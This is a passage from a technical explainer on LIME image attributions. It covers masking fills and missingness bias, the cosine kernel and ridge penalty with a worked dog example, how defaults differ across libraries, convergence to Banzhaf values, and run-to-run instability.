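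Jain and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they removed the top-ranked patches and recorded how quickly the prediction changed. For the ResNet, removing random patches changed the prediction about as quickly as removing the ones LIME had selected. For the transformer, removing LIME's patches changed it clearly faster. The ResNet result casts doubt on the test as well as on LIME, because both black out patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out, LIME's selection did better than a random one for that model too.

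Neither remedy suits someone who can only send images to a classifier and read the scores, because deleting tokens requires access to the inside of the network and retraining produces a different network from the one in use. Switching to a transformer does not fully solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues found that transformers handled black patches better than the ResNet did, but not as well as they handled deleted tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

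Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on unaltered images. If $q_c$ is the share of masked images assigned to class $c$ and $p_c$ the share of unaltered ones, the bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_c q_c \ln(q_c/p_c)$, which is zero if the shares are equal. For example, if a two-class model labels half of the unaltered scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$.

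The proposed remedy, MCal, corrects the network's logits without changing the network itself. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class, both fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. On the brain scans, this improved both LIME's and SHAP's results on a test of whether the top-ranked regions alone could preserve the model's confidence.

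MCal needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with a commercial API. Its training target is questionable because the correction is trained to preserve the original answer on every masked image, even when the mask hides the tumour and an attribution method needs to detect the change in answer. The resulting map also describes the classifier and its correction together, rather than the classifier alone.

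Unrealistic masked images also create a security problem, because they let a model behave differently while it is being explained than in ordinary use.

### Does inpainting help?

If unrealistic images cause the problem, a realistic fill should reduce it. Agarwal and Nguyen first checked how well different fills remove an object. They replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs with one of four fills and counted how often an Inception V3 network still predicted the correct class.

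| Fill in place of the bird | Correct class |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur is the weakest fill here. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, the network's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32 after the entire image was blurred. This gives KernelSHAP a high intercept, because the intercept is the network's output on the fully hidden image. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it is not necessarily the best fill. The network can misclassify the image because no trace of the bird remains or because the noise itself disrupts the prediction, and accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

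Agarwal and Nguyen then replaced LIME's grey fill with DeepFill, an inpainting network, and called the result LIME-G. On ImageNet, the share of images in which the map failed to locate the object fell from 28.05% to 26.55%. The average class probability in a deletion test, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117. The two versions were about equal on a third measure, which crops the image to its most important region and checks whether the network still recognises the object. The gains are modest, and LIME-G has to run a second neural network on every mask.

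*Inpainting Insights* repeated the comparison with a newer inpainting network, LaMa, and used LIME's mean-colour default as the baseline instead of grey. It measured realism as the distance between an Inception network's internal features on a set of real images and on a set of altered ones, so a lower score is better. LaMa scored 6.7, mean colour 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, which shows that a generated fill can be less realistic than a flat colour. DeepFill may have scored worse partly because it struggles when little of the image remains. Agarwal and Nguyen saw it paint feathers and beaks into the background when only the bird was visible.

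| Fill | Cropping score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | −1.64 | 0.723 | 8.7 |
| LaMa | −1.77 | 0.852 | 12.1 |

The cropping scores and times come from inpainting only the hidden area, while the agreement figures come from inpainting the hidden area plus a 5-pixel margin. LaMa's advantage in the cropping score is small compared with the variation between the 100 test images, whose scores have an interquartile range of more than one point.

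The stability results seem to contradict Agarwal and Nguyen, who found LIME-G more consistent than LIME across random sets of masks. The different baselines probably account for much of this. Grey pushes many outputs close to zero, which leaves little variation for the regression to fit, while mean colour changes the image less. The studies also used different segmentations, and Agarwal and Nguyen used 500 masks per explanation instead of 1,000. Stability is still a poor reason to prefer mean colour, because the fill leaves a uniform superpixel unchanged and so gives it a value near zero in every run.

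Inpainting can also restore the object that the mask was meant to hide. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left a thin rim of red pixels, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. *Inpainting Insights* treats this as a failure and widens each hidden area by a few pixels so that the network paints background instead. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, though, LaMa's fill was roughly right, because an image with a red rim around the gap most likely contains rose hips. Widening the area instead tests how the classifier would respond if the object were not there. It also makes neighbouring superpixels overlap, so hiding one changes some of the pixels of the next, and each coefficient no longer reflects a single superpixel.

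## LIME's masks, cosine kernel and ridge regression

Once the superpixels and the fill are fixed, every mask $z$ has a definite masked output $v(z)$. The remaining choices are which masks to query, how to weight them, and how to fit the surrogate. These choices differ somewhat between the 2016 paper and the LIME library, and other libraries that offer LIME differ from both.

### Drawing the masks

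The library keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all $2^d$ masks are equally likely.

LIME draws its 1,000 default masks at random, except for the first, which keeps every superpixel, so the classifier always scores the unaltered photograph once. LIME's documentation describes the first row of the table as the original data point, and the fitting code depends on this. TensorWatch, a Microsoft debugging library, contains a copy of that code. Its *explain_instance_with_data()* function evaluates the fitted surrogate on the first row and returns the result as the surrogate's prediction for the original image.

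The other masks rarely leave the image close to the original. The number of superpixels a mask keeps, $k$, follows a binomial distribution. With 60 superpixels, its mean is 30 and its standard deviation is about 3.9, so roughly 91% of masks keep between 24 and 36. Only about one mask in 15,000 keeps 45 or more, so apart from the untouched image, a run of 1,000 masks will usually contain none with at least three quarters of the superpixels intact.

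### The cosine kernel

LIME measures how close a mask is to the mask of all ones by the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$D(z, \mathbf{1}) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot \mathbf{1}}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{1} \rVert}.$$

For a mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ superpixels, the product $z \cdot \mathbf{1}$ adds up the mask's ones and equals $k$. The length of the mask is $\sqrt{k}$, because squaring a one or a zero changes nothing, and the length of the all-ones mask is $\sqrt{d}$. The distance is therefore

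$$D = 1 - \frac{k}{\sqrt{k}\sqrt{d}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

The cosine kernel turns this distance into a weight:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default for images is 0.25, which makes the denominator 0.125.

| Share of superpixels kept | Cosine distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
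| 75% | 0.134 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.293 | 0.503 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.0003 |

(A mask of all zeros has no direction, so its angle is undefined. The last row uses the value that the simplified formula gives at $k = 0$.)

The weight depends only on how many superpixels the mask hides, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out. It doesn't depend on which ones they are, their size or how much the fill changes them. In the dog photograph, hiding the 1,000-pixel head gives the same weight, 0.764, as hiding the 6,000 pixels of grass. If the fill leaves a uniform sky unchanged, hiding the sky still lowers the weight, even though the classifier receives the same picture.

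### How local the fit is

The "local" in LIME's name refers to this weighting. Ribeiro and colleagues draw samples both near the original and far from it, and use the kernel to give the nearby ones more weight. They expect the weights to make the method fairly robust to sampling noise.

With 60 superpixels, most masks keep a similar number, so the default kernel has little effect. A mask that keeps 24 superpixels gets a weight of 0.34, one that keeps 30 gets 0.50, and one that keeps 36 gets 0.67. Nine masks in ten keep between 24 and 36, so their weights differ by at most a factor of about two. Averaged over all masks, the weighted share of superpixels kept is about 0.51, compared with 0.50 without the kernel. The untouched image has a weight of 1, while the other 999 masks have a combined weight of about 500.

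The regression therefore describes how the classifier responds to images with about half their superpixels replaced. These images are very different from the original photograph, and missingness bias can be severe on them.

### Solving the dog example

With only three superpixels, masks close to the original are common and the kernel matters more. The one mask that keeps all three superpixels has weight 1, the three that keep two have weight 0.7638 each, the three that keep one have weight 0.2395 each, and the one that keeps none has weight 0.0003.

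We start with no penalty and one copy of each of the eight masks. The four equations of weighted least squares then need only a few sums. The weights of all eight masks add up to 4.010. The weights of the masks that keep a given superpixel add up to $1 + 2 \times 0.7638 + 0.2395 = 2.767$, and those of the masks that keep a given pair add up to $1 + 0.7638 = 1.764$.

The right-hand sides are sums of weight times output. For the head, the relevant masks are the four that keep it, with outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5:

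$$1 \times 0.9 + 0.7638 \times 0.9 + 0.7638 \times 0.5 + 0.2395 \times 0.5 = 2.089.$$

The complete system is

$$
\begin{aligned}
4.010\,b_0 + 2.767\,b_1 + 2.767\,b_2 + 2.767\,b_3 &= 2.314\\
2.767\,b_0 + 2.767\,b_1 + 1.764\,b_2 + 1.764\,b_3 &= 2.089\\
2.767\,b_0 + 1.764\,b_1 + 2.767\,b_2 + 1.764\,b_3 &= 1.788\\
2.767\,b_0 + 1.764\,b_1 + 1.764\,b_2 + 2.767\,b_3 &= 1.459
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the body's equation from the head's leaves $1.003\,(b_1 - b_2) = 0.301$, so the head's coefficient is 0.300 higher than the body's. Subtracting the grass's equation from the body's shows that the body's coefficient is 0.328 higher than the grass's. With these differences, the first two equations give coefficients of 0.631 for the head, 0.331 for the body and 0.002 for the grass, and an intercept of −0.088.

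The head's coefficient lies between its two true effects, 0.4 with the body hidden and 0.7 with the body visible. It is closer to 0.7 because the masks that show the body have more weight. If all masks had equal weight, the head would get 0.55 and the body 0.25. The grass gets a small positive value because no additive surrogate can fit the interaction between head and body exactly.

| Visible superpixels | Weight | Masked output | Surrogate |
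|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 1 | 0.9 | 0.876 |
| Head, body | 0.764 | 0.9 | 0.873 |
| Head, grass | 0.764 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Body, grass | 0.764 | 0.2 | 0.245 |
| Head | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0.543 |
| Body | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0.243 |
| Grass | 0.240 | 0.1 | −0.086 |
| None | 0.0003 | 0.1 | −0.088 |

The surrogate predicts 0.876 for the original image, so LIME's attributions and intercept do not add up to the model's score of 0.9. For the fully hidden image, the surrogate predicts a negative probability. This error adds almost nothing to the regression's loss because that mask's weight is only 0.0003.

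LIME's fitting function also returns the surrogate's weighted $R^2$, which is 0.97 here. Because the errors are weighted, $R^2$ can be high even when the surrogate makes large errors on masks with little weight. It also doesn't measure how the head and body interact.

### The ridge penalty

LIME's default penalty on large coefficients turns weighted least squares into ridge regression, which minimises

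$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi\big(z^{(i)}\big)\Big(v\big(z^{(i)}\big) - b_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j z^{(i)}_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j^2 .$$

The ridge penalty $\lambda$ is 1. In matrix form, the solution is

$$b = (A^\top W A + \lambda J)^{-1} A^\top W v,$$

where $J$ is the identity matrix with its first diagonal entry, the one for the intercept, set to zero.

LIME calls scikit-learn's *Ridge*, which penalises the coefficients but not the intercept. In the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui give for LIME, the penalty covers the intercept as well, but they set $\lambda$ to zero for their analysis, so this doesn't affect their results. In practice, penalising the intercept would change the attributions. If a classifier's score rose by 0.5 on every image, an unpenalised intercept would absorb the whole change and the attributions would stay the same, but a penalised intercept would absorb only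 part of it, and some of the rest would end up in the superpixels' coefficients.

The penalty also guarantees a unique solution. It splits the credit equally between two superpixels that are always kept or hidden together, because two coefficients of 0.3 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 0.6 and one of zero.

How much a coefficient shrinks depends on the total weight of the data. With a single superpixel, total weight $W$ and a weighted share $p$ of masks that keep the superpixel, the ridge coefficient is

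$$b_1^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{W p(1-p)}{W p(1-p) + \lambda}\; b_1^{\text{unpenalised}} .$$

When half the weight is on each side, the fraction becomes $W/(W + 4\lambda)$. This also approximates the fraction well for many superpixels if the masks keep and hide them nearly independently. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, $W$ is about 500 and the coefficients shrink by about 0.8%. Garreau and Mardaoui also treat the penalty as negligible, because the squared errors grow with the number of masks, here 1,000, while the penalty grows with the number of superpixels, around 100.

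For the dog example, 1,000 random masks contain each of the eight possible masks about 125 times, so every number in the system of equations is about 125 times larger. The penalty then adds 1 to the coefficient of $b_1$ in the head's equation, of $b_2$ in the body's and of $b_3$ in the grass's. After the equations are divided by 125, these three coefficients are 2.775 instead of 2.767. With only 25 masks, each possible mask appears about three times, and the penalty raises the coefficients to 3.087.

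| Fit | Intercept | Head | Body | Grass | Prediction for the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.088 | 0.631 | 0.331 | 0.002 | 0.876 |
| $\lambda = 1$, 1,000 masks | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.326 | 0.000 | 0.872 |
| $\lambda = 1$, 25 masks | 0.152 | 0.440 | 0.213 | −0.036 | 0.768 |

These figures use the average composition of a random set of masks, so they show the effect of the penalty without sampling noise. They also treat the first mask as random. Fixing it to all ones changes the coefficients in the last row by about 0.01 and makes no visible difference with 1,000 masks.

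The grass has a negative coefficient because of the kernel, even though one would expect the penalty to pull it towards zero. Masks that hide nearly everything have very little weight, so if the grass is hidden, the head is probably visible. By weight, the head is visible in 81% of the masks that hide the grass but in only 64% of those that keep it, and the same goes for the body. The average output is therefore lower with the grass visible (0.53) than with it hidden (0.69). Ordinary least squares corrects for this by assigning the difference to the head and body. When the penalty shrinks their coefficients, the correction is incomplete, and some of the difference stays with the grass.

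### When the penalty takes over

With the ridge penalty, the fit depends on the absolute size of the weights as well as their ratios, whereas without it, multiplying every weight by 0.001 would change nothing. This dependence on absolute size becomes a problem when someone reduces the bandwidth to make LIME more local, because nearly all the masks then have tiny weights.

For 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, the expected effects are:

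| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Weight of a mask that keeps 30 | Total weight of the random masks | Weighted share kept | Shrinkage with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.57 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 99% |

At a bandwidth of 0.05, the untouched image has about thirty times the weight of all the other masks combined. Because it shows every superpixel, it cannot help distinguish one from another. The random masks could, but their weights are so small relative to the ridge penalty that the attributions shrink towards zero. Even at this bandwidth, the fit has moved only part of the way towards the original image, because the random masks with any noticeable weight still hide about a third of the superpixels.

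In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) find that small sample weights contribute to LIME's instability between runs because they let the ridge penalty dominate and make the coefficients converge slowly. They also object that LIME's samples are not local and lie too close to the reference image, in which every superpixel is hidden.

Part of their remedy is to draw each mask with a probability proportional to its weight and count every draw equally, instead of drawing all masks with equal probability and then discounting most of them. Without a penalty, both procedures approach the same coefficients as the number of masks grows, but a penalty can make the results very different. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the 1,000 masks would have a total weight of 1,000 instead of 0.03, and a penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficients by less than 1%.

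Under the library's default settings for images, the penalty removes only about 0.8%, so this diagnosis does not apply. If two default runs on 60 superpixels disagree, the limited number of masks is the more likely cause.

Whether a bandwidth is small also depends on the distance measure. For images, the LIME library uses cosine distance by default, although its description of the kernel refers to Euclidean distances, and the user can switch to Euclidean distance. The Euclidean distance between a mask and the all-ones mask is the square root of the number of hidden superpixels. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, hiding one superpixel then reduces the weight to 0.0003, and hiding 30 reduces it to about $10^{-104}$. A user who switches to Euclidean distance without changing the bandwidth will get attributions of practically zero everywhere. For tabular data, LIME uses Euclidean distance by default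 and avoids this problem by setting the bandwidth to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

### Selecting superpixels before the fit

LIME can restrict the surrogate to a limited number of superpixels. It selects them first and then fits the ridge regression to those alone. The library offers three ways of selecting them:

- Forward selection starts with no superpixels and adds them one at a time. This is slow if the user wants many.
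- The "highest weights" option fits a model to all the superpixels and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients.
- The Lasso option penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Unlike ridge regression, this sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A strong penalty removes every superpixel, and as it weakens they enter the model one after another.

The automatic setting uses forward selection to select up to six superpixels and "highest weights" to select more. The default limit for images is 100,000 superpixels, far more than any normal partition produces, so LIME keeps them all unless the user lowers the limit.

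Lowering it can change the coefficients of the superpixels that remain. Suppose the surrogate for the dog photograph may use only the head. The head's coefficient is then the weighted average output with the head visible (0.755) minus the weighted average with it hidden (0.181), which is 0.574 instead of 0.631. The body still varies across the altered images and is visible less often when the head is visible, so leaving the body out of the regression lowers the head's coefficient. With 60 superpixels and the default kernel, the masks hide each superpixel almost independently of the others, so this effect is much smaller.

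The library also uses the name "num_features" for a separate setting in its display function, where it defaults to 5 and only controls how many superpixels the picture highlights. Lowering the limit there simplifies the picture without changing the regression.

### The 2016 paper and the library

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure that differs from the library at almost every step of the fit.

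| Step | 2016 paper | LIME library |
|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels kept | Drawn uniformly | Binomial, about half |
| Distance for images | L2 (Euclidean) | Cosine distance between masks |
| Kernel | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | $\exp(-D^2/(2\nu^2))$ |
| Selection | Lasso, at most $K$ superpixels | None in effect |
| Final fit | Weighted least squares | Weighted ridge regression |

The kernel formulas differ only in notation. A bandwidth $\nu$ of 0.25 in the library corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.35 in the paper.

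How the masks are drawn matters much more. The paper's algorithm picks the number of superpixels to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many at random. With 60 superpixels, about a quarter of its masks keep 45 or more, compared with one in 15,000 of the library's masks. With the library's cosine kernel, the paper's masks would raise the weighted share of superpixels kept from 0.51 to about 0.71. Much of the locality that the paper describes therefore depends on how it draws the masks, and changing the library's bandwidth cannot restore that locality without making the weights very small.

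The paper's distance compares the altered image with the original instead of comparing masks, so the weight depends on how much the pixels change. In the dog example, if the fill changes every pixel by the same amount, the squared distance is proportional to the hidden area. With a bandwidth that reduces the weight to 0.90 when the head is hidden, hiding the body reduces it to 0.73 and hiding the grass to 0.53. Masks that hide large regions therefore count for less, and hiding a region that the fill leaves unchanged does not reduce the weight. The pixel distance is arguably a better measure of closeness, but the right bandwidth then depends on the image's size, its content and the fill.

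The paper uses the Lasso only to choose the $K$ superpixels, then fits their coefficients by least squares without a penalty so that they do not shrink. To explain the Inception network's predictions for a picture of a dog and a guitar, Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10. The library also offers Lasso selection, but follows it with ridge regression.

### Defaults in other libraries

Software that offers "LIME" for images may use quite different settings. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* shows a Python wrapper that calls the original LIME library but passes a bandwidth of 25 instead of 0.25. Since the cosine distance between a mask and the original cannot exceed 1, the smallest possible weight is $\exp(-1/1250)$, or 0.9992, so the kernel weights all masks almost equally. In the dog example, the unpenalised coefficients become 0.55, 0.25 and 0, with an intercept of 0.025. The value of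 25 may come from a confusion of units, since 0.25 is 25%.

For 60 superpixels, the hundredfold change in bandwidth matters less than its size suggests, because the default kernel was already nearly flat over the usual masks. Two other settings in DIANNA may have more effect. DIANNA draws 5,000 masks instead of 1,000, which reduces the noise, and it limits the surrogate to 10 superpixels. If the user asks for the numerical scores, every other superpixel gets a zero, even the one that ranked eleventh.

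Xplique, another Python library, has its own implementation, which draws 150 masks and sets the ridge penalty to 2. Like the 2016 paper, it measures the Euclidean distance between images, with a bandwidth of 45. According to the library's *LIME* page, the bandwidth has to suit the size of the input, or all the weights may be close to zero and the results poor or undefined.

A rough calculation shows how much the weights depend on image size and pixel scale. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mask replaces half the image with grey, and the typical change in a hidden value is 0.25. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the distance is $\sqrt{75{,}264 \times 0.25^2}$, or about 69. For a 299 by 299 image, it is about 92. If the weight has the form given in the 2016 paper, $\exp(-D^2/45^2)$, a typical mask gets a weight of 0.10 on the smaller image and 0.016 on the larger.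 With 150 masks and a penalty of 2, the coefficients shrink by roughly 35% and 77% respectively. Enlarging a photograph would therefore weaken its attributions even if the classifier's outputs stayed the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the weights are effectively zero.

With so little effective data, the random composition of the masks affects some coefficients more than others, so their ranking can change as well as their size. This shrinkage would do little harm if it reduced every coefficient by the same factor, because the ranking would stay the same.

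VisuaLIME uses cosine distance but draws only 64 masks, and the first need not keep the whole image. With its SLIC setting of 250 superpixels, the surrogate has 251 unknowns and only 64 observations. Least squares alone would have infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, so the result depends heavily on the penalty. VisuaLIME uses Bayesian ridge regression, which estimates the penalty's strength from the data.

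LIME's documentation describes the masking probability as the probability of removing a superpixel, but the code uses it as the probability of keeping one. This makes no difference at the default of 0.5, but a user who enters 0.1 to hide a tenth of the image would hide nine tenths of it.

Euranova's LIME explainer uses different settings again, with 500 masks, a masking probability of 0.5 and 100 superpixels, or about five masks per unknown. The description "LIME with default settings" therefore does not identify the calculation. To reproduce it, a reader needs the library and its version, the number of masks and superpixels, the distance and bandwidth, the penalty, and any limit on the number of superpixels in the surrogate.

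## What LIME's coefficients measure and how much they vary

LIME fits its surrogate to a random selection of masks, so each coefficient is a fixed value plus an error that changes from run to run. The attribution measures the fixed value, which the coefficient would approach as the number of masks grew. The size of the error determines how much a reader can rely on a single run.

### The limit as masks are added

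Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the ridge penalty, LIME's fitted coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of random masks grows. Their theorem covers any classifier with a bounded score, such as a probability. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\eta$, with enough masks, the vector of coefficients lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the limit with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The limit depends on the classifier, image, superpixels, fill and bandwidth, but not on which masks LIME draws.

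The theorem gives little practical guidance on how many masks are enough. The number it requires grows in proportion to $d^7$, $e^{4/\nu^2}$ and $1/\epsilon^2$, so doubling the number of superpixels $d$ multiplies it by more than 128. For 60 superpixels, a probability score and the default bandwidth of 0.25, the full formula requires about $3 \times 10^{49}$ masks to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

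LIME converges much faster than this, because the proof relies on worst-case bounds. Ordinary regression theory gives a more realistic estimate. If all masks have nearly the same weight, the standard error of a coefficient (its typical distance from the limit) is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the typical size of a residual and $n$ the number of masks. With 1,000 masks and residuals of about 0.15, the standard error is 0.0095. For 60 coefficients and the intercept together, the error is about 0.08, already within the tolerance of 0.1.

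### The link to the Banzhaf value

At the default bandwidth, the formula for the limit is complicated. It becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large and every mask has the same weight. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is then

$$b_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v]\big),$$

or twice the difference between the average output with the superpixel visible and the average output overall. Since half of all masks keep superpixel $j$, the overall average is $\tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_j = 1] + \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_j = 0]$. Substituting this gives

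$$b_j = \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid z_j = 0] = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S} \big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other superpixels and $v(S)$ is the output when only the superpixels in $S$ are visible. This is the Banzhaf value, which originated in the study of voting power. It is the effect of revealing superpixel $j$, averaged with equal weight over everything else that could be visible. In the dog example, the head's Banzhaf value is 0.55, the average of its two effects, 0.4 and 0.7.

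For an image with 60 superpixels, LIME's default coefficients are close to Banzhaf values because the default kernel is nearly flat over the usual masks. Changing the masking probability affects the coefficients much more than the kernel does. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies LIME to networks that predict people's judgments of how authentic an image is. It keeps each superpixel with probability 0.7, so the coefficients measure the effect of revealing a superpixel when about 70% of the others are visible.

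The limit is also linear in the model. If a classifier's score is the average of two networks' scores, each of its LIME coefficients is the average of the two networks' coefficients, provided the superpixels, fill and kernel are the same. If the masks are also the same, this holds exactly in a finite sample, even with the ridge penalty, because the ridge solution is a linear function of the masked outputs.

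### Linear models and pattern detectors

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the limit for two simple models. The first multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $w_u$ and adds up the results. Its coefficients are

$$b_j = \sum_{u \in \text{superpixel } j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u),$$

where $r_u$ is the replacement value. Revealing superpixel $j$ changes each of its pixels from $r_u$ to $x_u$, and in a linear model this has the same effect whatever else is visible. The masked outputs are therefore exactly additive, so without a penalty neither the bandwidth nor the random choice of masks makes any difference.

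The formula shows another weakness of filling superpixels with their mean colour. Suppose a superpixel has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a weight of 1. They contribute 2.0 to the score, so with a black fill the coefficient is 2.0. The mean-colour fill changes all four values to 0.5, which also add up to 2.0, so the coefficient is zero. A model that responds only to a region's average brightness will therefore appear to ignore that region, even if it is strongly textured.

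The second model detects a pattern by scoring 1 if every pixel in a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the pattern and the fill is black. If the pattern lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel's coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. If the pattern spans $p$ superpixels, revealing one of them changes the score only when the other $p - 1$ are already visible. With equal weights, this happens in a fraction $1/2^{p-1}$ of the possible combinations of the other superpixels, so each of the $p$ superpixels gets a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$. Shapley values would give each of them $1/p$. Garreau and Mardaoui found that five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit agreed well with their theory.

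The table extends the calculation to the sum of the coefficients, the surrogate's $R^2$ and the standard error, all for equally weighted masks.

| Superpixels sharing the pattern | Coefficient of each | Sum of coefficients | Surrogate $R^2$ | Standard error with 1,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
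| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

In every row, hiding any one of these superpixels lowers the score from 1 to 0. But with ten superpixels, the coefficients are tiny and no larger than their standard error, because only about one random mask in a thousand leaves all ten visible. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes a failure in which LIME finds no relevant region and all the coefficients are small and nearly uniform. The rarity of masks that show the whole pattern may be one reason for this failure.

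As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, the coefficients don't depend on how much of the pattern each superpixel contains. If a slightly different segmentation moves one pixel of the pattern from a large superpixel into its neighbour, the coefficients change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, although the classifier and the image are the same.

### Comparison with integrated gradients

The result for linear models suggests that the slopes of a linear approximation should predict LIME's coefficients for a more complicated classifier, if the approximation describes the classifier well between the original image and the replacement image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017.

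The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. A single gradient can be misleading, since it may be close to zero when the network is very confident. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from the replacement to the original:

$$\text{IG}_u = (x_u - r_u) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)}{\partial x_u}\, d\alpha .$$

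Garreau and Mardaoui approximated the integral with 20 steps and summed the results within each superpixel. They used the Jaccard coefficient to measure the overlap between the five superpixels with the highest positive totals and LIME's top five. They ran this comparison on 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
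|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

The larger photographs have 60 superpixels on average, and two random selections of five from 60 would score about 0.05. A score of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. The results date from 2021, and the ImageNet networks are convolutional models already a few years old by then, so the results are weak evidence of how well the link holds for today's image classifiers. Overlap also doesn't show that either method is right, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which one explained the networks better.

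The link between LIME and integrated gradients does not hold for models that are not smooth. A random forest's output is constant over small regions of its input and jumps between them. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so integrated gradients assigns zero to every superpixel, while LIME still detects the jumps because it replaces whole superpixels. The pattern detector behaves in the same way.

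Even for smooth models, LIME and integrated gradients can disagree when several superpixels interact. Integrated gradients uses images in which every superpixel has faded equally, whereas LIME uses images in which each is either intact or replaced. Suppose the score is the product of the brightness of five superpixels, each 1 in the original and 0 in the replacement. When all five have brightness $\alpha$, the gradient for any one of them is $\alpha^4$. Integrated gradients averages this from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$, which gives each superpixel 0.2. LIME's coefficient is 0.063 if all masked images are weighted equally.

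### Why two runs differ

If the image, superpixels and settings stay the same, two runs of LIME differ only because of their random masks. The standard error shows which differences between coefficients are likely to persist with a new set of masks. Suppose the coefficients of two superpixels approach 0.05 and 0.04 as the number of masks grows. With 1,000 masks and residuals of about 0.15, LIME would rank the two in the wrong order in nearly a quarter of runs. Quadrupling the number of masks halves the standard error, so with 16,000 masks this would happen in about one run in 700.

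For equally weighted masks, the ratio of a typical coefficient to its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d} \cdot \frac{R^2}{1 - R^2}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in all possible masked outputs that the best linear surrogate would explain. With 1,000 masks and 60 superpixels, the ratio is 4.1 if $R^2$ is 0.5, but only 1.4 if $R^2$ is 0.1. A classifier with strong interactions therefore needs more masks, as does a finer partition. This is consistent with an example in *GLIME*, where two runs with 16,384 masks each still disagreed noticeably and $R^2$ was close to zero.

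The segmentation can introduce variation too. Quickshift adds a tiny amount of random noise to the densities to break ties, and the LIME library picks a new seed for this noise unless the user sets one. Ties are most likely in areas of uniform colour. If the boundaries move between two runs, the superpixels differ and their coefficients can't be compared one by one. Measuring the variation caused by the masks alone requires keeping the superpixels fixed.

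Setting the random seed makes LIME return the same map every time, but Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, call this an "illusion of stability". The map still contains the error from sampling one set of masks, and the user can no longer see that error.

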